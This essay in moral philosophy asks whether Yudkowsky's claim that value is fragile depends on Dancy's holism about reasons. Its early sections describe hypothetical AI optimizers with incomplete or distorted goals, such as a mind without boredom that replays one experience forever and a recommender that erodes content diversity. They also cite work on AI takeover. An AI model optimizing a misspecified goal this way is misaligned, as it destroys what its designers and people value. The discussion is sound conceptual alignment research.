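# Does the fragility of value presuppose holism about reasons?

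## The two claims and how to test whether one needs the other

The fragility of value is a claim about the long-run future that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, put forward in the essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). His best-known example is a mind that shares every human value except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. The mind controls all of the universe it can ever reach, settles on one highly optimized experience, and replays it until the end of time. Yudkowsky thinks this future would be worth almost nothing, even though the mind lacks only one human value.

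Holism about reasons is the claim in moral philosophy that what counts in favour of something in one case may count for nothing in another, or may count against it. Its chief defender, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, holds that this is true of reasons in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives one of his examples. Something in front of you looks red, which is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But suppose you also believe that a drug you swallowed earlier has swapped the two colours in your vision, so that anything blue now appears red and anything red appears blue. The red look is then a reason to believe that the thing is blue.

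The fragility of value may presuppose holism about reasons, its opposite, or neither. Holism seems a plausible candidate because fragility implies that an experience can lose all its worth once repetition surrounds it. This looks like Dancy's point about context, applied to the whole universe.

### Goals that leave something out

An optimizer is an agent that picks, from the outcomes it can reach, the one that scores highest on its goal, which is the rule for scoring outcomes. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe AI systems this way, as a specified goal plus an algorithm that computes the best behaviour for it, and ask what happens when the goal covers only some of what its designer cares about. Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being.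 Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer puts revenue and engagement into the goal and omits the rest.

That is an incomplete goal, meaning that it is right about some dimensions of value but leaves out at least one. A dimension of value is anything that makes a future better or worse. Everything the goal does include can be correct. Revenue and engagement do matter to this designer, just as gold mattered to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and made no exception for food.

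The harm comes from scarcity. The score does not measure diversity, so the optimizer cuts diverse content only to free attention and screen space for content that scores higher. A weak optimizer may leave the omitted dimension roughly unchanged, but a strong one keeps reducing it for as long as doing so raises the score.

Yudkowsky described a similar case involving boredom in an earlier essay, *In Praise of Boredom*. An agent with no taste for novelty will still explore at first, because it might find something better. As the search yields less, the agent searches less and repeats the best option it has found more often. Yudkowsky uses "boredom" more for a lasting preference for a stream of new things to learn than for the unpleasant feeling. The preference doesn't apply to every activity, since nobody needs variety in breathing. Trivial changes also don't satisfy it, so playing the same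 level of a video game with slightly different pixel colours still counts as repetition.

The fragility of value is the claim that strongly optimizing a goal that leaves out one dimension of value yields a future with almost no value. Yudkowsky gives two more examples. In one, a mind pursues the feeling of having made a discovery or found a perfect lover, and does not care whether either is real. In the other, an agent makes real discoveries but nobody is conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky holds that more than one such omission would have this result on its own, but not that every omission would.

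### Reasons that change sides

A reason for an action, in the sense that matters here, is something that favours it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes reasons of this kind from what a person ought to do all things considered. If an action would break a promise, that counts against it, and if the person means it kindly, that counts for it. Each of these is a contribution to the overall verdict, which is what the person ought to do given all the contributions.

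Holism is a claim about what each consideration contributes to a verdict. Holists and atomists agree that verdicts vary with the circumstances. Breaking a promise may be wrong on Monday and right on Tuesday, when a life depends on breaking it. Atomists, who reject Dancy's holism, can easily explain this. The promise counted against the action on both days, but on Tuesday the need to save a life outweighed it.

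Dancy built the drug case to shut off that account. After the drug, the red look is not a feeble reason to believe "red" that loses to stronger reasons to believe "blue". It has stopped being any reason at all to believe "red". Dancy finds the same pattern in reasons for action. That something is against the law is often a reason not to do it, but for someone protesting against a law that meddles in private life, it can be a reason to go ahead. (Atomists have a reply, which is that the full reason was always larger than "it looks red" or "it is illegal".)

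In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Dancy defines holism as the view that something that gives a reason on one occasion may be "no reason at all, or an opposite reason" on another. Atomism is the view that a feature that is a reason in one case must remain a reason in any other and "retain the same polarity" (Dancy 2004, quoted in Donnan 2008). A feature's polarity is whether it counts for or against.

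### Why the claims look alike

Yudkowsky and Dancy make different claims, though both seem to deny that anyone can assess values one at a time. Yudkowsky denies that getting nine tenths of the values right secures nine tenths of the value, so his claim is about how much survives when something is missing. Dancy's claim is about whether a feature counts for or against something when it is present. He denies that seeing how it counts in one case settles how it will count in the next.

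The two claims also differ in kind. Fragility is about the worth of whole futures, and it depends partly on facts outside ethics, such as which futures the optimizer can reach, how scarce resources are and how strongly it optimizes. If the mind Yudkowsky imagines were weak, its incomplete goal might do little damage, even though human values would be the same. Holism is about how features bear on particular actions and beliefs. It doesn't depend on those facts, and it would be just as true or false in a world without powerful agents.

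Comparing the two therefore requires a small assumption, that each dimension of value is a feature that can count for or against a future, and so for or against bringing that future about. We can then ask Dancy's question about pleasure or novelty, as well as about the red look. Does novelty count in favour of every future that contains it, or only of some? The assumption is a modest one to put to Dancy, since he takes holism to be true of reasons in general.

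### "Values are complex" and "values interact"

The commonest mistake in this area is to take one of these two slogans for fragility, or for holism, or for both at once.

In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky distinguishes complexity from fragility. Human values are complex in the sense that a full specification of them would be long and contain many independent facts that no simple rule generates. Fragility is the further claim that value falls rapidly as errors enter the specification. If an exact specification takes 1,000 bytes, an AI that has 950 of them might produce none of the value rather than 95% of it. The Alignment Forum compares this to dialling nine out of ten digits of a phone number correctly, which does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the friend they meant to call.

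Length alone does not produce that result. If there were a thousand equally important goods, each made from its own supplies so that more of one never meant less of another, a goal that omitted fifty of them would still deliver 95% of the value. Value would then be complex but quite robust. If the worth of a future were instead its happiness multiplied by its variety, value would be about as simple as it could be, yet an optimizer that sacrificed all variety for happiness would produce a future worth nothing.

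Complexity does not entail holism either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), atomists "can allow for significant pluralism and complexity". Someone who thinks there are forty kinds of good, each of which counts in favour wherever it occurs, has a complicated view of value but is still an atomist.

"Values interact" is the more tempting of the two slogans because interaction sounds like what Dancy has in mind. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) makes a claim related to fragility, suggesting that the value of the future may be something like a product of many factors, including happiness, autonomy and diversity. Suppose a future is scored from 0 to 1 on five factors, and it gets 0.95 on four of them and 0.05 on the last. Its average score is 0.77, but the product is about 0.04.

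The factors in this model interact strongly, since the value of extra happiness depends on the level of everything else. If one score were exactly zero, improving the other factors would achieve nothing, but Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that every score is above zero. Raising any one of them then always makes the future better, and the other scores affect only how much better. Holism as Dancy defines it requires that a feature that counts in favour in one context can count for nothing, or against, in another. Interaction doesn't guarantee fragility either. Cheese and wine are better together than apart, but cheese alone still provides most of what makes the supper good.

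Chappell (2005), in *Ethics without Principles*, a review with the same title as Dancy's book, similarly complains that the looser slogan that context matters in ethics is a truism no one serious on either side disputes. Dancy's view is distinctive because it holds that any fact, or almost any, could count for an action, against it, or not at all.

### The test

Fragility presupposes holism only if there is no consistent case in which fragility is true and holism is false. A single such case, called a countermodel, is therefore enough to refute the claim of dependence. The same test applies to whether fragility presupposes atomism. A countermodel can be invented, and it need not be likely or describe attractive values, as long as it does not contradict itself.

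Philosophers have already used this method on holism. Dancy and others argued from holism to particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on principles. Their opponents replied with an example from Kant. On one reading, Kant thinks that the happiness an action would bring counts in its favour if and only if that happiness, and the means of getting it, are consistent with the categorical imperative, his supreme principle of morality. Whether happiness counts in favour of an action then varies from case to case, as holists say reasons do, but a principle governs the variation. The example shows that holism is compatible with principles, even if Kant's ethics is wrong.

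Dancy replied that under holism any such principles would be "cosmic accidents", a reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records. His opponents dispute this, but the reply does point to a limit of the method. A countermodel shows that one claim can be true without the other, but not whether one makes the other more likely. Even if fragility doesn't presuppose holism, a holist might still have more reason than an atomist to expect fragile futures, though showing that would take a separate argument.

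A countermodel for fragility needs a rule that fixes how each dimension of value counts in every possible future, because holism and atomism are claims about all cases and a single future is compatible with both. It also needs an optimizer with an incomplete goal and a range of futures it can reach, because otherwise leaving a dimension of value out of the goal couldn't ruin anything. In the table below, the rule determines the column, and the optimizer's choice then determines the row.

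| | Holist: a dimension can lose or reverse its polarity | Atomist: every dimension keeps its polarity |
|---|---|---|
| **Fragile:** the omission costs almost all value | Open. A consistent case here would refute "fragility presupposes atomism". | Open. A consistent case here would refute "fragility presupposes holism". |
| **Not fragile:** much of the value survives | Open. A consistent case here would refute "holism is enough for fragility". | Open. A consistent case here would refute "atomism is enough for fragility". |

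The two columns leave out mixed views. On the strict reading, holism is the claim that every reason could behave differently in some possible case. Someone who thinks that pleasure always counts in favour, but that illegality only sometimes does, is therefore neither a holist nor an atomist. The test doesn't need a third column for such views, because a fragile future under atomism is already a case of fragility without holism, and a fragile future under holism is a case of fragility without atomism.

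## Stating the fragility claim precisely

Two people who agree about what is valuable can still disagree about whether value is fragile, because they may have different cases in mind. One may be picturing a superintelligence that maximizes a fixed formula forever, and the other a company's AI system whose owners correct it every few months. To decide which cases show fragility, they first have to specify what changes in the goal, how large the change is and by what measure, how strongly the system optimizes, and how much value is lost and by whose standard.

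Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* leaves the fragility claim partly open. Its main claim is that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". (Metamorals are roughly the standards by which people improve their morals.) That claim covers a machine that wants only paperclips and fills the universe with them. The essay's boredom example is a near miss, in which a mind has every human value except boredom. Only the near miss matters for the comparison with holism. Someone could think it would turn out fairly well and still agree that a universe of paperclips is worthless.

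### Carlsmith's versions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates several fragility claims in *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024). One, the fragility of human value, is that extreme optimization for slightly wrong values tends to produce places that are valueless by human standards. A more general version is that if any two agents' values differ slightly after some idealized process of thinking them through, a future that one agent optimizes very intensely will by default be quite low in value for the other.

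The general version has easy exceptions. Suppose one agent wants at least one paperclip to exist and another wants as many as possible. The second agent's ideal universe completely satisfies the first, though the first agent's ideal universe may not satisfy the second. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering wouldn't much mind a universe of paperclips. And an agent that gives some weight to another agent's values may produce a universe that is also good by those values. So the general version can at most describe what usually happens.

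Carlsmith separates fragility from the claim that agents who start with slightly different desires and convictions will end up with at least somewhat different values after reflection. Fragility concerns what happens if their values do end up different. Either claim could be true without the other. A wide range of people might converge on exactly the same values, even though the slightest remaining difference would be disastrous under optimization. Or people might never quite converge but still like each other's ideal futures well enough. If both claims are true, most people should expect to be unenthusiastic about a future that anyone else optimizes. Carlsmith doubts this. His best guess is that slightly different versions of the same person would often reach the same values, and he wouldn't be surprised to find other people's ideal futures pretty great.

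He also gives the version used here, which leaves out reflection and compares two value systems directly. One is the true standard of value, and the other is the incomplete goal.

It matters whose standard counts. In *An even deeper atheism*, an earlier essay, Carlsmith mentions friends who see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience forever, or with living in a machine that supplies blissful illusions. These friends would ruin the universe by Yudkowsky's standard if they controlled it, but they would see no loss in the endless replay, so by their standard a goal without boredom isn't missing anything. A countermodel avoids this dispute because it includes its own rule for what is valuable, and any loss is judged by that rule.

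Carlsmith also considers a variant in which many agents with slightly different values optimize the future at the same time. He hasn't seen a very strong argument that having many optimizers would help someone whose exact values none of them share. People often feel that it would, and ordinary life gives the feeling some support, since a selfish person with very little power usually keeps some property and freedom in a world that others run. The test below uses a single optimizer.

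### Why strong optimization matters

The closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that Carlsmith has found is called extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. Suppose a teacher grades essays by length. Among thirty essays from a class, the longer ones may well be better, so the longest is a decent pick. But if the teacher could search every possible document, nearly all of the longest ones would be gibberish.

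Carlsmith's general argument is that a slightly wrong goal and the true standard tend to favour the same things within a limited range of outcomes, but no longer correlate across the far larger range that extreme optimization searches. There, even the highest possible score on the wrong goal gives no information about an outcome's true value, so the best estimate is the average value of an outcome picked at random. Anyone who thinks a random arrangement of matter is worth about nothing would therefore expect the optimized future to be worth about nothing too.

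Carlsmith doesn't regard this as conclusive, and says someone still has to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. The last step also fails for people who care mainly about suffering, because a random arrangement of matter contains very little of it.

The argument has a further problem when the goal is incomplete. The mind without boredom chooses its future because it contains an enormous amount of whatever the goal does include, such as pleasure, so that future is nothing like a random arrangement of matter. Extremal Goodhart gives a reason to expect that novelty will be at the level of chance. It can't show that the future as a whole is worthless, because that depends on how much the pleasure is worth without novelty.

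The argument is more convincing as an account of why slightly wrong goals can look harmless for a long time. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's wellbeing consists in good experiences, in getting what the person wants, or in a list of goods that also includes friendship and knowledge. Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought point out that these theories have fairly similar practical implications today, since money, education and health help people on all of them. A civilization that could design new kinds of minds might be able to supply bliss without friendship, or satisfied desires with hardly any good experiences, and the theories' implications would then differ greatly. Carlsmith illustrates this with a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander, who likens moral theories to train lines around San Francisco that share a track for many stops and end on opposite sides of the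 map.

How much optimization it takes to lose most of what humans value depends on how far an AI's goals are from human values. A paperclip maker produces little that humans value even if it optimizes only weakly, because its goal is very different from theirs. Carlsmith contrasts this with an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. It is much less clear how hard this AI would have to optimize before it behaved very differently from one with the right concepts. The case for fragility therefore relies more on extreme optimization as the error in the goals gets smaller.

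Carlsmith also questions whether real agents would optimize that hard. An agent might get 99% of what it wants from a tiny share of the universe's resources and have little use for the rest, or it might care about rules of conduct as well as outcomes. These doubts matter a great deal to forecasts about AI but less to what fragility presupposes, because a countermodel can stipulate an optimizer that always picks the highest-scoring outcome. Carlsmith's later *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* also focuses on the highest-scoring outcome, describing fragility as the claim that the best available long-term outcome by a slightly wrong standard is likely to be roughly valueless by the true one.

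### Distance between goals

The meaning of "slightly wrong" is the least settled part of the claim, and an exchange between two AI safety researchers, Alex Turner and John Wentworth, shows how much the claim depends on it. Turner was reviewing Katja Grace's *But exactly how complex and fragile*, which questions whether a slightly wrong description of a good future would make most of the futures that fit it worthless. Part of Grace's case is that machine learning may get close enough. Turner thought the people debating her essay were arguing about different propositions.

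Turner argued that fragility measures how sensitive the desirability of the final outcome is to changes in the starting point, given the process that leads from one to the other. Such disturbances include changing the formula that a perfect maximizer follows and changing the training of a system that learns human values. The process also affects the outcome, since the same flawed recommendation algorithm would do less damage in a society that already knew how to manage such algorithms. The question "is value fragile?" therefore has no single answer, and Turner wanted people to specify which disturbances and processes they had in mind.

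Wentworth agreed with most of this but thought it lacked a measure of distance between goals. Two goals that seem close to a human may be far apart in an AI's concepts, and vice versa. He preferred to keep the process out of the definition so that people could study fragility once and reuse the answer in many scenarios. They would ask under which measures of distance human values are fragile, and the relevant measure would depend on the scenario.

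Let *u* be the true value of a future and *u′* its score under the goal being optimized. Among all the futures within reach, let *W* have the highest true value and *W′* the highest score. The loss from optimizing the wrong goal is *u(W)* − *u(W′)*, and value is fragile to a given change in the goal if this loss is large. The optimization process affects the loss only by determining which futures are within reach. Turner said this account was basically what he had meant.

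A simple bound, which Turner cited in a version for agents that collect rewards step by step, shows why the choice of measure matters so much. Suppose the goal's score is never off by more than some amount *ε* for any future within reach. Then:

*u(W′)* ≥ *u′(W′)* − *ε* ≥ *u′(W)* − *ε* ≥ *u(W)* − 2*ε*

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because the optimizer chose *W′*, the future with the highest score. The loss therefore cannot exceed 2*ε*, however strong the optimizer is. If "slightly wrong" means the score is nearly right for every reachable future, value is provably not fragile. If the best future is worth 100 and the optimizer produces one worth 5, the goal's score must be off by at least 47.5 points for some future.

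The goal without boredom lacks only one entry on a list of human values. But it gives the endless replay a superb score, and if Yudkowsky is right, the true value of the replay is close to zero. Fragility is surprising because a goal can leave out so little and still misjudge an outcome so badly. So the claim is interesting only if the size of the error in a goal is measured by how many dimensions the goal gets wrong.

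### Omission and distortion

A goal can get a dimension wrong by omitting or distorting it. Yudkowsky's examples in *Value is Fragile* are all omissions: boredom, contact with reality, conscious experience. But his claim that value falls rapidly as errors enter a specification also covers distortion, and Carlsmith quotes him applying it to a slightly altered definition of happiness.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a small mathematical example to show how bad distortion can be when goals give some credit to a means as if it were an end. Suppose Alice dislikes vegetables and eats them only for her health. An AI assistant that sees her choose them over ice cream may conclude that she enjoys them.

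In their mathematical example, an agent moves between three states. It spends most of its time in the first, where it gets no reward. The second is a means to an end, and the agent loses 1 point for every step it spends there. The third is the end and gives a large reward, but the agent then returns to the first state for another long wait. If the reward is 1,000 points and a round trip takes 100 steps, an agent that keeps making the trip gets about 10 points per step.

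A distorted goal might give 50 points, a twentieth of the reward, for each step at the means instead of −1. Under that goal, staying there forever scores 50 points per step, while making the trip scores only about 10.5. The optimizer therefore stays and earns a true value of −1 per step, the worst average possible in this example. Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens however slightly a goal mixes means with ends in this way, provided the reward is large enough and the wait long enough. This doesn't conflict with the bound. An error of 51 points is small compared with a reward of 1,000, but large compared with the 10 points per step that the best behaviour earns.

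This goal omits nothing that matters. It includes the end, at its correct reward, yet the future still goes as badly as it can. Distortion may also be the more realistic danger. In a recent comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says current AI technology is too crude to produce the "close miss" of the original essay, in which an AI cares about love, happiness and novelty but not about music or freedom. He expects goals that are roughly right on the training examples but have their maximum somewhere very different from what the designers hoped.

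Omission is still the better choice for comparing fragility with holism. An omission leaves the rest of the goal correct, so it is easier to see what causes the loss. A distorted goal can go wrong because it misstates the conditions under which something counts in favour, which would bring context into the example from the start.

"Correct about everything else" needs a definition that works whether or not the value of a future is a sum. If it is a sum, leaving out a dimension means deleting a term. One definition that works in both cases is that the goal scores every future as if the omitted dimension were at the level it has in the best attainable future. The mind without boredom fits this definition well, because it rates the millionth replay of an experience as though it were still fresh.

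Suppose the best attainable future has a novelty of 6, and the goal holds novelty fixed at that level. The optimizer is considering a future with a happiness of 8 and no novelty. If value is happiness plus novelty, this future is worth 8, but the goal scores it as 14. If value is happiness times novelty, it is worth 0, but the goal scores it as 48. In both cases the goal's score varies only with happiness, so the optimizer will maximize happiness regardless of the effect on novelty.

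### Putting a number on "almost no value"

Percentages of value make sense only on a scale with a meaningful zero. Suppose extinction is worth 0, the endless replay 1 and the best future 100. The replay then has 1% of the best future's value. If we instead set the zero at a universe of torture 900 points below extinction, the replay would be worth 901 out of 1,000, or about 90%, even though the facts and the preferences would be the same.

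Moorhouse and MacAskill set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of the best feasible future at 1. A future is worth *p* if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a chance *p* of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. For example, a future worth 0.5 is exactly as good as a coin flip between the two. Futures worse than extinction have negative values.

This works only for moral views on which any two gambles can be compared and the usual axioms of expected utility theory hold, such as transitivity (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C). On a view where some futures can't be compared, "almost no value" may have no numerical meaning.

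Put in terms of gambles, fragility is a bolder claim than it sounds. If the endless replay is worth 0.01, then a 2% chance of the best future with a 98% chance of extinction is better than the replay for certain. Many people who would call the replay dull or pointless might hesitate to take that gamble, and if they refuse it after careful thought, they don't regard the replay as nearly worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill feel some of this resistance even to a much weaker claim. They find it unintuitive that a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction could be better than a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful, although they end up thinking that most futures fall far short. In one of their examples, which is close to the boredom case, a future made up almost entirely of identical lives, each as good as possible on its own, could lose almost all its value if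 diversity matters.

Their scale needs one adjustment for the test. They define "best feasible" as a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity. An optimizer with few resources might fall far short of that even with a perfect goal, and the shortfall would be wrongly attributed to its goal. So the test assigns a value of 1 to the best future that this particular optimizer could have reached.

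### The version to test

The weakest form of the claim is that an omission loses some value, so the optimizer ends up below 1 on this scale. Hardly anyone would deny this for a dimension that matters and takes resources to provide. A stronger form is that most of the value is lost and the optimizer ends up below 0.5. An even stronger form is that the optimizer ends up at 0 or very close to 0, with a future about as good as extinction. Yudkowsky's wording is at this end of the range, since *Value is Fragile* describes a future that "becomes null".

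A separate question is how many dimensions have this effect. The claim would be true in a minimal sense if only one did, and it would be extravagant if it covered every dimension people care about. Yudkowsky's position is that more than one does, but not all.

The version to test takes Yudkowsky's number of dimensions and the middle amount of loss:

> For each of at least two dimensions of value, fully optimizing a goal that omits that dimension but gets everything else right yields less than half of the best attainable value.

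If several reachable futures tie for the goal's highest score, all of them have to fall below half, so that the result doesn't depend on luck.

Half is a more lenient threshold than Yudkowsky's, so every case that is fragile by his standard is also fragile by this one. If the lenient version requires holism, his does too. But a countermodel without holism in which the optimizer ends up at 0.4 would show only that losing most of the value doesn't require holism, and losing nearly all of it still might. A countermodel refutes the dependence for Yudkowsky's own claim only if the optimizer ends up close to 0. The choice of threshold doesn't affect the cases in which value is supposed to survive, because a future that keeps more than half of its value isn't fragile by either standard.

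## Stating holism and atomism precisely

Suppose that helping people counts heavily in favour of an action when they are in trouble, and only slightly when they aren't. By Jonathan Dancy's definition, an atomist can accept this, because the help counts in favour both times. By the definition in Tucker's *A Holist Balance Scale* (2023), the same case makes atomism false, because the help counts for different amounts. The choice of definition affects any comparison with fragility. Many people think that one good thing can be worth more or less depending on what accompanies it. If that view alone made them holists, one could easily conclude that fragility needs holism without addressing Dancy's claim.

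### What can happen and what does happen

Dancy defines holism as the view that a reason in one case may be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another. The word "may" is important. The strict reading applies this definition to every reason, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even then, some features might in fact count the same way every time, as long as they could have counted differently.

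Even if every funny remark ever made had been better for being funny, holism would still be true as long as someone could make a remark whose humour didn't count in its favour. A survey of real cases therefore can't refute holism. Atomism is easier to refute, since it takes only one possible case in which a feature that counts in favour elsewhere counts for nothing or counts against.

Dancy doesn't always insist on the strict version. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allows that some reasons might be invariant and denies only that moral thought depends on a supply of them. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, quotes him conceding that there may be a "privileged few" reasons that context can't affect, probably including the deliberate infliction of undeserved pain. On this looser reading, holism is the view that being a reason doesn't require constancy, even if a few reasons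 are constant because of what they are about. A holist countermodel can satisfy both readings if every dimension of value in it changes polarity in some possible future.

Holism also needs a limit on what counts as a feature. Berker points out that the strict version is otherwise easy to refute, because a feature can include a complete description of the occasion. "Being a lie told in exactly these circumstances" can't change polarity between contexts, because it occurs in only one. Following the holist Margaret Little, Berker suggests restricting the claim to features that people can specify in a finite or helpful way.

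### One remark in several settings

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Dancy's terms with a funny remark. An enabler lets the humour count as a reason to make the remark, and a disabler stops it from counting. An intensifier makes the humour count for more, and an attenuator makes it count for less. In the table below, humour normally adds 4 points to the case for speaking. The numbers and some of the settings are invented.

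| Setting | Role of the setting | What the humour contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The audience will appreciate the joke | Enabler | +4 |
| Nobody present will understand it | The enabler is missing | 0 |
| The mood is too gloomy, and the joke would lift it | Intensifier | +7 |
| The audience has just sat through a dozen jokes | Attenuator | +1 |
| The remark is offensive | Disabler | 0 |
| The remark would interrupt a minute's silence | Reverses the polarity | −4 |

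Only the settings in which humour contributes 0 or −4 support holism in Dancy's sense. The gloomy mood and the dozen jokes change how much the humour counts, but not whether it counts in favour.

On Dancy's view, the audience's appreciation is part of the background against which the humour is a reason to make the remark, rather than a second reason to make it. Offensiveness can play two roles. It is a disabler, because it takes away the 4 points that the humour would have added, and it is also a reason against the remark, which contributes negative points of its own.

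Tucker defines the roles more exactly by giving each potential reason a default weight, the weight it has apart from any particular context. An enabler explains why something with no default weight has weight in a certain context, and a disabler explains why something with default weight has none there. Intensifiers (Tucker calls them amplifiers) and attenuators explain any remaining change in weight.

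These definitions allow two descriptions of the first two rows of the table. If humour has no weight until someone appreciates it, the receptive audience is an enabler. If humour counts unless something interferes, it needs no enabler, and the baffled audience is a disabler. The descriptions differ in what they leave to be explained, but the humour counts in the same cases on both, so the choice between them doesn't affect whether holism is true.

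### Disabled and outweighed reasons

Suppose the remark's offensiveness counts 7 points against it. If the offensiveness outweighs the humour, the humour still counts 4 points in favour, and the total is 4 − 7 = −3. If the offensiveness disables the humour, the humour counts for nothing and the total is −7. The speaker should keep quiet either way, so people easily confuse outweighing with disabling.

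They can lead to different verdicts when another consideration is added. Suppose the remark would also silence a bully, which is worth 5 points. If the humour still counts, the total is 4 − 7 + 5 = 2, and the speaker should make the remark. If it doesn't count, the total is −7 + 5 = −2, and the speaker should stay silent.

We could test which description is right by comparing the remark with one that is just as offensive but not funny. If the funny one is less objectionable, its humour seems to count in its favour. This test relies on what Berker calls the removal conception, on which a reason for an action is something whose removal would make the action less right. Dancy rejects this as a definition, because removing one feature can change how the others count. He imagines doing something good for a friend, partly as an expression of the friendship. Doing the same thing for someone who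 wasn't a friend might be even better. He thinks the friendship is a reason for the action, although there would be more reason for it without the friendship.

The dispute affects how to read numerical models. When a formula gives the value of a future, the simplest way to find a dimension's polarity is to raise its level, hold the others fixed and see whether the value goes up. This is a version of the removal test, and it is reasonable when the formula's dimensions vary separately. But a follower of Dancy could accept the numbers and still question whether they show what each dimension contributes.

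### Three meanings of "atomism"

Dancy complains that people usually picture weighing reasons as like weighing groceries on a kitchen scale, where each item weighs the same whatever else is in the pan. This picture combines three ideas. Constant polarity means that a feature always counts on the same side. Constant weight means that it also always counts for the same amount. Additivity means that the total weight of the reasons on one side is the sum of their individual weights. Dancy's official definition of atomism requires only constant polarity. Tucker also requires constant weight, and treats additivity as a further thesis.

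Constant weight implies constant polarity, since a weight in this sense includes a direction. Constant polarity doesn't imply either of the other two. Tucker has an example in which an action could benefit two people, Bert and Ernie, and the second benefit matters less than the first. Suppose benefiting either alone gives 10 points of reason to act, and benefiting both gives 16. Each benefit always counts in favour, so polarity is constant. But if the weight of a benefit is the difference it makes, Bert's benefit has a weight of 10 when Ernie gets nothing and 6 when Ernie benefits too. The total of 16 isn't the sum of the weights either, since adding the weights the benefits have alone gives 20, and adding the weights they have when both people benefit gives 12.

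Tucker shows that we can keep additivity by measuring weight differently. On this measure, when both people benefit, each benefit attenuates the other, so each has a weight of 8, and 8 + 8 = 16. Additivity then holds, but constant weight fails. So it is hard to tell whether a writer has rejected additivity until they explain how to measure each contribution. Constant polarity holds in this case on either measure, because both benefits still count in favour.

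Berker describes two traditional theories that help separate the three ideas. A utilitarian who cares only about pleasure and pain gives equal amounts of pleasure equal weight in every situation, then adds up the pleasure and subtracts the pain. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher writing in 1930, thought that breaking a promise always counts against an action but that no general rule fixes how heavily it counts. On Berker's reading, Ross then added up the weights.

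| View | Constant polarity | Constant weight | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism about pleasure and pain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ross, as Berker reads him | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bert and Ernie, measured by the difference each benefit makes | Yes | No | No |
| Dancy | No | No | Not in general |

Ross is an atomist by Dancy's definition and a holist by Tucker's. The same ambiguity weakens an argument that Tucker considers one of the best for holism. A man can save either his wife or two strangers, and it seems permissible for him to save his wife. One explanation is that the marriage is an additional reason, alongside her wellbeing. Tucker thinks this misdescribes the husband's motives, since it gives him two things to save, a wife and a marriage. Tucker finds it more natural to say that the husband has one concern, his wife, and that the marriage intensifies this concern so that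 it matters at least as much as the two strangers' lives. Even if Tucker is right, the wife's wellbeing counts in favour of saving her with or without the marriage, so the case is evidence against constant weight but not against constant polarity.

### Atomism about value

Fragility is a claim about value, and philosophers have a parallel set of terms for the value of parts and wholes. Campbell Brown (2007), in *Two Kinds of Holism about Values*, defines two conditions that together imply atomism about value. Fletcher (2010), in *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism*, states them roughly as follows:

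- Invariability: a thing has the same intrinsic value, meaning value for its own sake, in every context in which it appears.
- Additivity: the intrinsic value of a whole made of two parts that don't overlap is the sum of the intrinsic values of the parts.

Let *V*(*x*) be the value of *x* taken by itself, and *V*<sub>w</sub>(*x*) its value as a part of the whole *w*. Invariability means that *V*<sub>w</sub>(*x*) = *V*(*x*) for every *w* that contains *x*. Someone who rejects invariability can sensibly add only the values that the parts have inside the whole, so additivity for a whole made of *x* and *y* becomes *V*(*w*) = *V*<sub>w</sub>(*x*) + *V*<sub>w</sub>(*y*). If both conditions hold, *V*(*w*) = *V*(*x*) + *V*(*y*), so we can calculate the value of the whole from the values of its parts taken separately.

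Brown considers that result absurd and concludes that one of the conditions must be rejected. Brown says that Dancy rejects invariability, while G. E. Moore, with his doctrine of "organic unities", rejects additivity. Fletcher thinks Dancy rejects both, because Dancy also allows a part to contribute less value to a whole than the part has in that whole.

One of Fletcher's examples is a man who enjoys believing that a woman admires him. The pleasure might be worth +5 if she does admire him and −5 if she actually loathes him. This violates invariability, but additivity can hold even when a part's polarity changes, because we can still add the part's value in each situation to the values of the other parts.

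Dancy's claim about reasons denies constant polarity and therefore constant weight, which is the closest thing reasons have to invariability. It doesn't by itself deny additivity. Dancy rejects additivity separately, in a passage that Berker quotes, where he writes that reasons need not combine "in any simply additive way".

Rejecting invariability doesn't make someone a holist in Dancy's sense. If the man's pleasure fell from +5 to +1 when his admirer turned out to be indifferent, invariability would fail, but the pleasure would still count in favour.

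### The whole-reason objection

Dancy's examples all depend on describing reasons briefly. "I promised" is usually a reason to act, but it may not be one if the promised action is immoral or if someone forced me to promise. An atomist can answer that the full reason was always "I promised, the action isn't immoral, and nobody forced me to promise", and can add another clause if someone finds another exception. Once the clauses cover every exception, the atomist has a whole reason, a description that includes all of the holist's enablers and always counts in favour of acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes views of this kind to Jonathan Bennett, Roger Crisp, Brad Hooker and Joseph Raz.

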